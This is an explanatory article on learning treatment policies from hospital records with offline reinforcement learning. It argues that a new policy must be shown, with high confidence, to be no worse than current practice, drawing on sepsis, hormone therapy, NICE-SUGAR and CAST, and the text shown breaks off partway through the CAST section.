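# Learning a treatment policy from past patient records and showing it is no worse than current practice

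## A treatment policy learned from past patients, and what would make it safe to use

Hospital records show what doctors observed in their patients, which treatments they chose and how the patients fared. A computer can search those records for a better way to choose treatments. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) used the motivating example of a sometimes fatal disease that doctors already have a way of treating. An analysis of their past cases could yield a better way, and Thomas asked what would make it safe to use.

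A treatment policy is a rule that determines which treatment a patient receives, or the probability of each treatment, given the patient's observed condition. The doctors in the example follow one even if nobody has written it down. Their policy is closed-loop, meaning that the next treatment depends on how the patient responded to the last, as when a doctor raises a dose because the first had no effect. A ten-day course of tablets that runs to its end regardless of the patient's progress is not closed-loop.

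Thomas calls a new policy safe if and only if there is a guarantee, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the policy doctors follow now. Patients may still die under a policy that is safe in this sense, as they do under the present one. The standard concerns the average over patients, so a policy could meet it even if some patients fared worse than they otherwise would have. Thomas judges safety by what the records allow one to conclude about a policy, and uses "good" and "bad" to describe how it actually performs. A new policy might therefore save more lives than the old one and still not count as safe, because there are too few records to show that it does.

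Thomas extends the definition to any application where a policy is already in use and a worse one could be costly or dangerous. Little of the reasoning is specific to medicine. The existing policy provides a standard of comparison and a stock of records, and the possible loss is a reason to want the guarantee before switching. One of his test problems comes from digital marketing, where a worse policy loses clicks. He also calls a learning method safe if it guarantees with high confidence that every change it makes to the policy will be an improvement. Such a method must be able to propose no change, and his algorithms return "No Solution Found" when the records do not support one.

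### From a patient's chart to states, actions and rewards

The methods for learning a treatment policy come from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that learns a policy for a sequence of decisions from the rewards that followed earlier decisions. Health records typically contain vital signs, laboratory measurements, medication and other interventions over a patient's course of treatment (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*). Before these methods can use the records, an analyst has to divide each patient's record into steps and decide what counts, at each step, as the patient's condition, the doctor's choice and the result.

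Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, did this for sepsis, a condition in which organ dysfunction accompanies a suspected infection. They took 19,275 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database and divided each stay into four-hour steps. The *state* summarizes the patient's condition at a step using 47 features, including demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment chosen at that step. They considered intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and sorted the dose of each into five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had prescribed. This gives 25 possible actions. The *reward* is a number assigned to the patient's outcome. Here it is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient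 survived and negative if the patient died. The average stay lasted 13 steps, so a typical patient contributes 13 states, 13 actions and one final reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sequence a trajectory.

This description is simplified. Patients may also have received treatments outside the 25 actions, such as antibiotics. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field, that a chart entry may record that a doctor ordered a drug and not that a nurse gave it. Thomas uses "state" only for the patient's real condition and "observation" for what somebody measures or reports, such as the symptoms a nurse describes. A policy can respond only to observations. Gottesman and colleagues use "state" for the summary, a looser usage common in medical applications.

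A more recent study with a simpler structure, *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025), looked at 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by adults who needed extra oxygen soon after admission. The researchers modeled treatment as a daily choice, for up to eight days, of whether to give a loop diuretic, which makes the body excrete salt and water. Each day began at 6 a.m., because most doctors make their rounds shortly afterwards. The researchers used 243 numbers about each patient-day to assign it to one of 60 states. The reward was +100 if the patient was discharged alive and –100 if the patient died.

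### The value of a policy

In symbols, a policy π assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each action *a* in each state *s*. A policy that always picks the same treatment in the same state gives that treatment a probability of one. The value of a policy is the average total reward that patients would receive under it:

V(π) = average, over patients treated according to π, of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ)

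where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step and *r*ₜ the reward at the last. If survival earns 1, death earns 0 and nothing else earns anything, the value is simply the survival rate. With +100 and –100 the scale changes and the ranking of policies does not: 80 survivors in 100 patients give an average of 60 points, and each further survivor in the hundred adds two.

Many studies also apply a discount, which reduces a reward the later it comes, so a policy's value no longer depends only on the survival rate. Gottesman and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.95 for each step of delay. Of their patients, 21% died, so the undiscounted average would be 79 minus 21, or 58 points. Discounting over 13 steps reduces it to about 30. A policy can therefore raise its value by shortening stays as well as by preventing deaths. Thomas does not use a discount in his experiments.

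Two policies matter for safety. The first is *current practice*, the policy doctors followed when the records were made, which the technical literature calls the behaviour policy. It reflects what many doctors did, including where they disagreed, and is rarely a written rule, so analysts usually describe it with probabilities. Lee and colleagues estimated it for each of their 60 states by calculating how often doctors had given the diuretic. As a check, they used the estimated policy to predict mortality in a later group of patients and got 6.2%, the same as the observed mortality.

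The *candidate policy* is the new policy, proposed from the records and not yet used on patients. Candidates vary widely in how far they depart from current practice. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a cautious method that builds the policy from the treatments doctors already choose most often in each state, and can also take observed outcomes into account. The diuretic policy of Lee and colleagues is also cautious. It leaves the decision to the doctor in 36 of the 60 states, recommends what most doctors already do in 22, and departs from it in the other two.

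The records show whether patients lived or died under current practice, so we can calculate its value directly from them. No pat 	ients have been treated under the candidate policy, so we have to estimate its value from records made under a different policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. The usual methods give extra weight to patients whose recorded treatments happen to match the candidate policy.

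### Learning without experimenting on patients

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games and simulated robotics, where a program can play millions of rounds and lose most of them without harming anyone. The program learns partly by exploration. Riachi and colleagues give the example of occasionally taking a random action instead of the one that currently looks best. At a bedside, this would mean giving a patient a treatment only to see what happens. Gottesman and colleagues write that researchers do not want to experiment with patients' lives before they have some reason to think the new treatment strategy may be better than current practice.

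Trial and error can also be impractical. Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to get close to the best possible policy this way, but the guarantee can require an enormous number of trials. Thomas cites one that would need about 10¹⁷ steps, far more than the number of patients with any disease, to guarantee this on a toy problem in which the learner crosses a small grid of squares.

Whether exploration is ethical depends on the risk. Zhao notes that mobile-health researchers randomise as they go, for example in studies of phone messages that encourage physical activity, but that the same rapid randomisation would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. For a disease that can kill, learning therefore starts from existing records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

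An algorithm that learns only from past records cannot determine what would have happened under a treatment that doctors never gave. It also relies on the assumption that future patients will resemble past ones. Thomas states this assumption openly, and his guarantee holds only when it is true. In his medical example of how it can fail, bacteria have become resistant to a drug since the hospital collected its data, so an analysis of the old records will overestimate how well that drug works. He argues that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because without one the past could not inform any decision about the future.

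### Advising a doctor and controlling a device

The same candidate policy can run either as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor, who then decides, or inside a machine that delivers the treatment itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a machine a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes a device in which sensors measure something in the patient's body, an algorithm works out an adjustment, and the therapy changes automatically. Examples include insulin systems that respond to blood glucose and systems that adjust fluids or drugs acting on the blood vessels as blood pressure changes. The second example is close to the decision in sepsis. This engineering sense of "closed-loop" is narrower than Thomas's, which covers doctors who look at the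 patient again and reconsider the treatment themselves. The FDA expects automation to make treatment more timely and consistent, but it also warns of hazards when clinicians are less involved, including flaws in the algorithm and automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it.

For software that advises, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

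- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works from medical information about the patient or from other medical information, such as clinical studies.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

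Whether software legally counts as a device therefore depends on more than whether it advises or controls. Software that interprets the output of a continuous glucose monitor fails the first criterion, so it counts as a device even if a doctor makes every decision.

Zhao argues that the evidence demanded of a policy should rise with the immediacy and irreversibility of its actions, so a policy that controls treatment would need stronger evidence than one that advises doctors. Advice is difficult to evaluate for a different reason. Doctors may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so patients receive a joint policy of software and doctor. If doctors follow the candidate policy in half of all cases, an estimate of how patients would fare under the candidate alone does not describe the care they actually receive.

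### A worked example

Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients with the disease survive under current practice, which is close to the survival rate among the sepsis patients Gottesman and colleagues studied. If survival earns a reward of 1 and death a reward of 0, with no discount, the value of current practice is 0.80.

To keep the arithmetic short, each patient has only two treatment decisions, far fewer than the 13 of an average sepsis stay. The second decision may depend on how the patient responded to the first treatment, so the policies are closed-loop. The candidate policy assigns one treatment to each recorded condition. At each decision, doctors have chosen that treatment one time in four, and for simplicity this proportion is the same for every recorded condition. The candidate therefore differs from current practice most of the time, but it never assigns a treatment that doctors have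 not tried.

The hospital has records of 4,000 past patients. Analysts use 2,000 of them to propose the candidate policy and hold out the other 2,000 to test it.

Thomas explains that the split is needed, even though it leaves each stage with only half the data, because a search through many possible policies will favour those that did well among the patients it examined, partly by luck. Testing the winner on the same patients counts that luck twice. He compares this to testing a hypothesis on the data used to form it, and when he tried it in preliminary experiments, it approved bad policies too often. Held-out patients provide a fair test only if they played no part in choosing the candidate. If analysts tried one candidate after another on the same 2,000 patients until one passed, luck would again influence which candidate was chosen.

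Studies divide the records differently. Thomas uses a fifth of his to search for a policy and keeps the rest to test it. Gottesman and colleagues do the reverse. Lee and colleagues split theirs by date, learning from patients admitted in 2015–2018 and testing on those admitted in 2019. As Zhao stresses, a split by date also reveals changes in medical practice that a random split would hide.

In the worked example, the candidate policy's true survival rate is unknown. The policy counts as safe in Thomas's sense only if we can show from the 2,000 held-out patients, with high confidence, that at least 80 in 100 patients would survive under it.

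## Why the new policy, not current practice, carries the burden of proof

If the 2,000 held-out records in the worked example don't provide enough evidence to tell whether the candidate policy is good enough, the policy does not count as safe in Thomas's sense, and doctors carry on as before. They don't need evidence that the policy is bad, because its supporters have to show that it is good enough.

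The case for requiring evidence that a new policy is no worse than current practice before adopting it rests partly on the harm a mistake could do to patients and partly on how candidate policies come to look promising. Under less strict rules, hospitals could adopt whichever policy has the higher estimate, or switch to any promising policy and switch back if something goes wrong.

### What a worse policy would cost

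Suppose 5,000 patients a year have the disease. With 80% survival, 1,000 die. Under a policy with 78% survival, 1,100 would die. That is 100 extra deaths, or one for every 50 patients, each year the policy stays in use.

Doctors would probably not notice the extra deaths. If 50 hospitals shared the 5,000 patients equally, each would treat 100 a year and expect 22 deaths instead of 20. Chance alone typically moves the yearly count at a hospital of that size by about four deaths in either direction (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4). A hospital therefore cannot count on noticing the harm and switching back to current practice.

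Doctors accept a duty not to harm their patients. If a hospital discovers after a year that a new policy has caused deaths, it can withdraw the policy, but it cannot undo those deaths.

Patients who come to a hospital for treatment have also not agreed to take part in an experiment. If the hospital introduces an untested policy as routine care, they become its first test subjects, usually without knowing it. Researchers who run a trial must ask for consent, and routine care offers patients no comparable chance to refuse a new policy. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) describes NICE-SUGAR, a trial of insulin treatment. The trial needed approval from an ethics committee at every hospital and written consent from each patient or a legal surrogate, though in some cases researchers obtained consent after treatment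 had begun. Of the eligible patients, 1,202 declined to take part, and doctors objected to including another 1,094.

A policy can also repeat one error on a very large scale. Doctors make mistakes, but different doctors make different ones, and a colleague may catch them. A fixed policy gives the same recommendation for every patient with the same recorded condition, in every hospital that uses it. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to their sepsis records, the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Unless doctors overruled it, software with that flaw would endanger the sickest patients in every intensive care unit that installed it, rather than only those on one doctor's ward.

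### Choosing the best-looking policy

Hospitals usually cannot trust a promising estimate as it stands, which strengthens these arguments. Analysts compare many policies and propose the one with the highest estimate, which is probably highest partly because of luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

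Suppose analysts compare 20 policies, each with a true survival rate of 0.80, the same as current practice. Each policy's estimated survival rate has a standard error of 0.033, which is the typical size of its chance error. Observing fewer than 150 patients directly would give the same precision. An estimate from 2,000 records can be this imprecise because few of those patients happened to receive the treatments that the policy recommends at both decisions.

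If the 20 errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the largest of them will average 1.87 standard errors. The estimate for the best-looking policy will therefore be about

0.80 + 1.87 × 0.033 ≈ 0.86.

On paper this policy would save about 300 more patients a year out of 5,000. In reality it would save none.

A significance test does not solve the problem if analysts apply it to all 20 policies. A policy passes a one-sided test at the 5% level if its estimate is above about 0.854, which happens one time in 20 when its true value is 0.80. The chance that all 20 policies fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Thomas points out that if each of two policies is wrongly approved with probability at most δ, the chance of wrongly approving at least one can be as high as 2δ.

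| Policies compared, all with a true value of 0.80 | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 99% |

In practice the errors are correlated, because analysts estimate all the policies from the same records. Two policies that usually recommend the same treatments depend on mostly the same patients, so if more of those patients survive by chance, both estimates rise. This correlation weakens the effect. If it were 0.5 between every pair of estimates, the best of 20 would look like 0.84, and the chance of at least one false approval would fall to about one in three. The effect weakens less in a wide search, because policies that recommend different treatments depend on different patients. Searches can also cover far more than 20 policies.

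Luck affects observed survival rates most when there are few records. If a treatment has a true survival rate of 80% and doctors have given it to only ten patients, there is an 11% chance that all ten survived. Among 20 such treatments, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 90%. An algorithm that looks for the highest observed survival rate will tend to choose a treatment with a perfect record.

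The algorithm has to extrapolate where there are no records, which is how Gottesman and colleagues explain why it recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. No comparable patients went without treatment, so the algorithm rated an option that doctors rarely or never tried above treatments with known poor results.

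The same researchers also estimated the learned policy's value using a model built from the training records. On their scale, current practice was worth about 30 points, and an estimate of 50 would already imply that no patient died. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which also implies that stays were roughly half as long.

The worked example uses held-out patients to remove the inflation that comes from selection. Zhao also asks researchers to document the policies they rejected during development. Without this record, a reader cannot tell whether an estimate of 0.86 was the best of two estimates or of two hundred.

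### Hormone replacement therapy

Testing the policy on held-out patients corrects for luck, but not for an error shared by all of the records. Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known example of how large such an error can be.

Hormone therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause, and many doctors came to believe that it also protected the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, an article on trials whose results contradicted earlier studies, US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Several observational studies, in which researchers compare people who took a treatment with people who did not, supported the belief. A 1998 analysis of these studies put the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 for women who took estrogen alone and 0.66 for those who took estrogen with progestin. The 95% confidence interval for estrogen with progestin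 ran from 0.53 to 0.84, so chance was unlikely to explain the lower risk.

The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined treatment in a randomised trial. Its 40 clinical centres in the United States enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 received a daily hormone tablet and 8,102 a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for 8.5 years, but after an average of 5.2 years the trial's independent monitoring board recommended stopping it, because breast cancer in the hormone group had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

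*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported 37 cases of coronary heart disease per 10,000 women per year in the hormone group and 30 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 1.29, or a 29% higher rate, with an unadjusted 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. Adjusting for the board's repeated looks at the data widened the interval to between 0.85 and 1.97, so there is some doubt about whether the tablets harmed the heart. However, the one-third reduction suggested by the observational studies lies outside even this wider interval. Strokes rose by 41%, while hip fractures fell by about a third and colorectal cancer by 37%. Total mortality was almost the same in the two groups.

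Later trials and analyses broadly agree on heart disease. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled ten randomised trials with 38,908 participants and found no effect on coronary events or total mortality. It attributes the earlier results partly to confounding, since women who took hormones may have differed in diet or lifestyle from women who did not. If so, more records of the same kind would have made researchers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

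Confounding may not be the whole explanation. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, notes that most women in the trial started treatment long after menopause and that the risks may be different for women who start earlier. The type of treatment also matters. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that in a parallel trial of estrogen alone, the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 0.94 (interval 0.78 to 1.14). The observational studies may therefore have been partly right about some women. Even so, many women treated under a policy based on those studies would not have received the heart protection they were told to expect.

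One episode suggests that such problems are hard to find from records alone. An earlier randomised trial, in 2,763 women who already had heart disease, found no overall protection and an apparent increase in risk during the first year. The Writing Group recount that this surprised researchers, given the observational studies. Some of them went back to their own observational data and also found an early increase in risk among women with heart disease, which they had not found until the trial gave them a reason to look.

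### Intensive insulin treatment

Insulin treatment in intensive care is closer to the worked example because it is a closed-loop policy, in which staff measure a patient's blood glucose, adjust the insulin and measure again. High blood glucose is common in very sick patients and is associated with a higher risk of death, so keeping glucose in the normal range seemed sensible.

In 2001, a trial among mostly surgical patients in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer patients died when doctors aimed for a blood glucose range of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. A second trial at the same centre, in 2006, found no difference in mortality among 1,200 patients in a medical intensive care unit, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Intensive insulin therapy*. Many professional organisations nevertheless recommended tight glucose control.

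For NICE-SUGAR, Finfer and colleagues randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to one of two policies. The intensive policy aimed for a blood glucose level of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre. Under the conventional policy, staff gave insulin only when glucose rose above 180, and reduced and then stopped it when glucose fell below 144. Staff in both groups were guided by treatment algorithms on a central website. The researchers based the conventional target on surveys of doctors' practice in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, so the trial compared the intensive policy with something close to current practice.

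The intensive policy lowered average glucose as intended, to 115, compared with 144 in the conventional group, but it also led to more deaths. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5%) died under the intensive policy and 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) under the conventional one. The odds ratio was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). That is one extra death for every 38 patients. With 5,000 patients a year, it would be about 130 extra deaths a year, slightly more than in the worked example. Dangerously low blood glucose (severe hypoglycaemia) affected 6.8% of patients in the intensive group and 0.5% in the conventional group.

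At 28 days the death rates were 22.3% and 20.8%, a difference that chance could explain. If the researchers had stopped counting then, they would not have shown that the policy was harmful. Even at 90 days, they could not tell whether the harm came from low glucose, the insulin, something specific to their algorithm or another cause. They also could not rule out that tight control helps some patients.

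NICE-SUGAR shows that a policy can do well at one centre and then do worse than current practice across many. It is not an example of misleading hospital records, because the evidence for tight glucose control included a randomised trial. A candidate policy learned from records starts with weaker support than tight control had in 2001.

Both cases are famous partly because their results were surprising, so they do not show how often promising treatments fail. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* notes that systematic reviews have generally found good agreement between observational studies and randomised trials, but in one of those reviews, 62% of the comparisons on the same topic differed by more than 50% in the odds ratio. If 20% of patients die, raising the odds of death by half means that 27% die. An error of that size could easily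 account for the whole advantage of a candidate policy estimated to result in three fewer deaths per hundred patients.

### The cost of waiting

Withholding a better policy also causes deaths. Suppose the candidate's true survival rate is 83%. Of 5,000 patients a year, 850 would die under it instead of 1,000 under current practice, so each year of delay results in 150 more deaths. These deaths matter as much as those caused by a bad policy, but they are harder to see because nobody can tell which of the patients who died under current practice would have lived under the candidate.

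NICE-SUGAR took about four years from the first patient to the end of follow-up, and in this example a delay that long would lead to 600 more deaths. Gottesman and colleagues argue that it is unethical not to use data that could improve patients' health. They compare ignoring such records to telling doctors to learn only from their own experience and never from colleagues.

The objection is right that demanding proof can do harm. That is a reason to test faster and not to require certainty, but a weaker reason to adopt the candidate policy now. While doctors keep to current practice, researchers can go on collecting evidence, and if they reach a clear answer, the delay causes deaths only until then. If every hospital switches at once, there is no longer a comparison group. A later fall in survival from 80% to 78% could then be due to the policy, sicker patients or another change in care,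 and the extra deaths could continue for years before anyone identified the cause.

This reply works only if somebody is gathering the evidence. If nobody plans to test the candidate policy, waiting means 150 more deaths a year and produces no new evidence. Real uncertainty about which policy is better, which research ethicists call equipoise, also makes a randomised trial acceptable.

### Has current practice earned its place?

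Another objection is that the rule shows status quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement just because it exists. Current practice is a mixture of many doctors' habits, most of which may be untested, so demanding proof only from the new policy can seem unfair.

The two precedents give this objection some support. Hormone therapy was already among the most commonly prescribed treatments in the United States by the time of the Women's Health Initiative trial. Professional guidelines included tight glucose control before NICE-SUGAR, although Finfer and colleagues note that some doctors rarely used it. A rule that protected existing treatments would have shielded both from scrutiny.

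The candidate policy carries the burden of proof because we know less about how well it works, not because we assume that doctors are right. Hospitals have recorded what happened to 4,000 patients under current practice, so they know its survival rate with a standard error of about 0.006. The estimate for the candidate has a standard error of 0.033, about five times as large, and depends on further assumptions about how comparable the patients were.

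This reasoning favours whichever policy has a direct record, so it is not just favouritism towards current practice. If hospitals had followed the candidate policy for years, 80% of their 4,000 recorded patients had survived, and someone now used an estimate to argue for switching to today's practice, the burden of proof would fall on today's practice.

This answers the charge of bias but does not show that current practice is good. Knowing that 80% of patients survive under a mixture of treatments does not show which treatments help or harm. Millions of women took hormones before the trial, and their doctors still did not know whether the tablets protected the heart. The requirement protects patients from a change for the worse. It does not justify leaving current practice untested, and variation between doctors is a good reason to test it.

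### Acting on expected benefit

Someone who gives every death equal weight may reject the burden of proof. On this view, hospitals should adopt whichever policy they expect to save more patients, given everything they know now. Statistical confidence matters only so far as it affects that expectation.

Suppose that the candidate's true survival rate is either 83% or 78%, and let *p* be the probability that it is 83%. Adopting the candidate then saves 150 lives a year with probability *p* and costs 100 with probability 1 – *p*. The expected saving is

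150*p* – 100(1 – *p*) = 250*p* – 100 lives a year,

which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.40. A hospital that insisted on 95% certainty would turn down a candidate with a 90% chance of being better, even though adopting it would save 125 lives a year on average. Supporters of this view see no good reason to give up those lives.

The arithmetic is correct, but it needs a value for *p*, and the records do not supply one by themselves. Take the best-looking of the 20 policies, with its estimate of 0.86. At face value it would save 300 lives a year. A careful supporter of the expected-benefit view would combine that figure with the track record of similar policies. Suppose that policies found in this way have true survival rates that average 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard formula for combining the two gives a weight of 0.73 to the track record and 0.27 to the estimate,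 because the estimate is less precise:

0.73 × 0.79 + 0.27 × 0.86 ≈ 0.81.

The expected saving shrinks from 300 lives a year to about 45. If similar policies average 0.77 instead, the result is just over 0.79, and adopting the candidate would be expected to cause about 30 more deaths a year. The decision therefore depends on how learned treatment policies have done when doctors used them on patients. Zhao finds that researchers have developed many policies from past records but tested few of them as treatments, so there is little evidence about this.

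A high confidence level does not give *p* either. Thomas warns against reading his guarantee as the probability that an approved policy is good. An algorithm that hardly ever proposes a policy could meet the guarantee and still be wrong every time it proposes one.

Confounding makes the problem worse, because the usual standard error does not account for it. Before the Women's Health Initiative trial, anyone who calculated a probability from the observational studies alone would have been almost certain that combined hormone therapy protected the heart. If they had then used that probability to calculate expected benefit, they would have recommended the treatment for that purpose.

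Patients' lack of consent is also a reason for caution. Patients who accept routine care reasonably assume that their doctors have good grounds for it, and they have not agreed to a gamble, even one with favourable odds. This is a better reason than the argument that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That argument is less persuasive here than in many other cases, because doctors treat the patient under either policy and could cause harm under both.

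Medical researchers already treat possible harm and possible benefit differently. In the Women's Health Initiative trial, stopping because of increased breast cancer required a one-sided test at the 5% level, while stopping for benefit required a stricter test at 2.5%. The Writing Group also used stricter limits for harm in seven other outcomes, because checking so many outcomes increases the risk of a false alarm.

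The expected-benefit view is more convincing when the current policy does badly. If 80% of patients survive now, a new policy can save at most 20 more in every hundred and could lose as many as 80. If only 5% survive, it can lose at most five and might save many more, so it makes sense to accept weaker proof. Weaker proof can also be enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with phone messages that encourage exercise. A disease that most patients survive under current treatment, and that kills the rest, calls for the stricter standard, because a new policy could lose more patients than it could save and deaths can't be reversed.

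## Choosing the outcome, the baseline and the acceptable risk of error

Before anyone can test whether a candidate policy is "at least as good" as current practice, the phrase needs an exact meaning. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, define it through a probability. Their algorithm takes the records and returns either a new policy π or "No Solution Found". It is safe if

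Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with V(π) < baseline) ≤ δ.

The user chooses the baseline, which is the lowest acceptable value for the new policy, and δ (delta), which is the highest acceptable probability of returning a policy whose value is below the baseline. Returning no policy never counts as an error, because patients then stay on current practice.

The user also chooses the outcome, since V(π) depends on which outcomes are rewarded. In the worked example, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the baseline is 0.80 and δ is 0.05. Analysts should set the rewards, the baseline and δ before they test the candidate. Otherwise they could look at the estimate and then choose a baseline low enough for the candidate to pass.

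In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) use the term "safe reinforcement learning" more broadly, to also include methods that respect safety constraints during learning.

### A guarantee about the procedure

The candidate policy's true survival rate is fixed but unknown, and its estimated rate depends on which patients happen to be in the records. If a hospital could repeat the whole process many times, each time with new patients, at most 5% of the repetitions would end with a policy worse than the baseline. This guarantee applies to the procedure rather than to any one policy, because the same policy could pass with one hospital's records and fail with another's.

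An approved policy therefore need not have a 95% chance of being no worse than current practice. Suppose 1,000 research groups each test one candidate policy, and each estimated survival rate has a standard error of 0.033, as in the worked example. The true survival rate is 78% for 900 of the candidates and 83% for the other 100. To pass at δ = 0.05, a candidate needs an estimated survival rate of about 85.4%. About 23 of the 100 better policies reach that figure, but so do about 11 of the 900 worse ones, by luck. Only 1.1% of the groups approve a worse policy, which is well within δ, but about a third of the 34 approved policies are worse than current practice.

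### How small should δ be?

A smaller δ keeps out more bad policies and also more good ones. With the same standard error, the trade-off looks like this:

| δ | Estimated survival needed | Chance of approval if true survival is 78% | Chance of approval if true survival is 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.7% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 85.4% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 84.2% | 3% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 82.8% | 7% | 53% |

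No formula determines which row to choose, and Thomas leaves the choice to the user because the acceptable risk depends on the application. A hospital that rejects a good policy can test it again when it has more records, but a bad policy may stay in use for years before anyone notices. This is an argument for keeping δ small when mistakes can be fatal. More informative records help more than a larger δ. Halving the standard error would raise the chance of approving the better policy at δ = 0.05 from 23% to 57%.

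Policies with survival rates of 79.9% and 60% count equally as errors, although among 5,000 patients a year the first would lead to only five extra deaths and the second to 1,000. If the standard error is right, large errors are much less likely than small ones. For example, a policy with a true survival rate of 75% would pass the 5% test less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### Average care, guideline care or the best doctors

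The worked example uses the average outcome of recorded care as its baseline. This suits the goal of protecting patients from worse care, and hospitals can measure it directly, but it is still an estimate. If 80% of 4,000 recorded patients survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be 81%, so a cautious analyst would require the candidate policy to exceed 81%.

The choice of baseline can change whether a candidate policy is judged better or worse. Suppose 80% of patients survive under average care, 82% when doctors follow the guidelines and 84% under the best doctors. A candidate policy with a true survival rate of 83% is better than average care and guideline care but worse than the best doctors.

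Guideline care is a reasonable baseline where doctors often depart from the guidelines. A hospital could then save lives just by following the guidelines more closely, and a new policy that beats only average care may be worse than doing that. But guidelines can be wrong, as NICE-SUGAR showed for tight glucose control. A new policy with a death rate between those of the trial's two groups would have been better than the guidelines but worse than what many doctors were doing.

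Even identifying the best doctors is hard. If 40 doctors had each treated 100 patients and all had a true survival rate of 80%, the luckiest would typically show a rate of about 88%. Doctors with good results may also have had healthier patients. The same problem affects guideline care, since doctors may follow the guidelines in straightforward cases and depart from them in difficult ones. Estimates of how well either baseline performs are therefore almost as uncertain as the estimate for the candidate policy.

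The baseline also depends on which hospitals it averages over. If 80% of patients survive across 50 hospitals that pool their records, one of those hospitals may already save 85% of comparable patients. A policy that saves 82% would raise survival across the group but lower it at that hospital, so each hospital also needs to consider its own baseline.

### Allowing a small loss

Researchers sometimes accept a new treatment that could be slightly worse than the old one, as long as the loss is below a limit set in advance, called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin *m*, an error means returning a policy whose value is below the baseline minus *m*. The definition in Thomas and colleagues allows such a margin because the user can choose any baseline, but Thomas's original comparison with current practice has a margin of zero.

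A margin makes sense when the new policy has another advantage, such as fewer injections or less time in hospital. If the only hoped-for benefit is better survival, there is no reason to accept a possible loss of survival. A margin of two percentage points would mean accepting up to 100 more deaths a year among the 5,000 patients. It would lower the estimate needed from 85.4% to 83.4%, and a policy exactly as good as current practice would then pass 15% of the time instead of 5%.

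Small losses can also add up if each approved policy becomes the baseline for the next. Five approvals, each with a margin of two percentage points, could reduce survival from 80% to 70% without breaking the rule at any step. Keeping the original 80% as the baseline prevents this. The worked example uses a margin of zero.

### CAST and the danger of proxy outcomes

Death is the most important outcome, but each stay gives only one record of death or survival, and most patients survive. A proxy outcome is a measurement that usually correlates with the outcome of interest and is available sooner or more often. An algorithm can learn much faster from a blood test every four hours than from a single result at the end of a stay. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how a plausible proxy can mislead.

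A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, so that the left ventricle sometimes contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

CAST tested this in people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Randomisation began at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded were then randomised to an active drug or a placebo, without knowing which. Treatment had therefore already succeeded, by the proxy measure, in everyone who entered the comparison.

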